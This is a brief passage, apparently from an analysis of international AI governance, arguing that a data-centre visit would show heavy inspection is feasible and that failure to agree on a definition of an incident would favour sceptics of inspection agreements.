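A visit to one data centre would be the strongest evidence that heavy inspection is possible, because both governments would have to overcome their fears about secrets. If several meetings of the dialogue have produced no shared definition of an incident, the sceptics will have the better case, since any inspection agreement would require the two sides to define far more.
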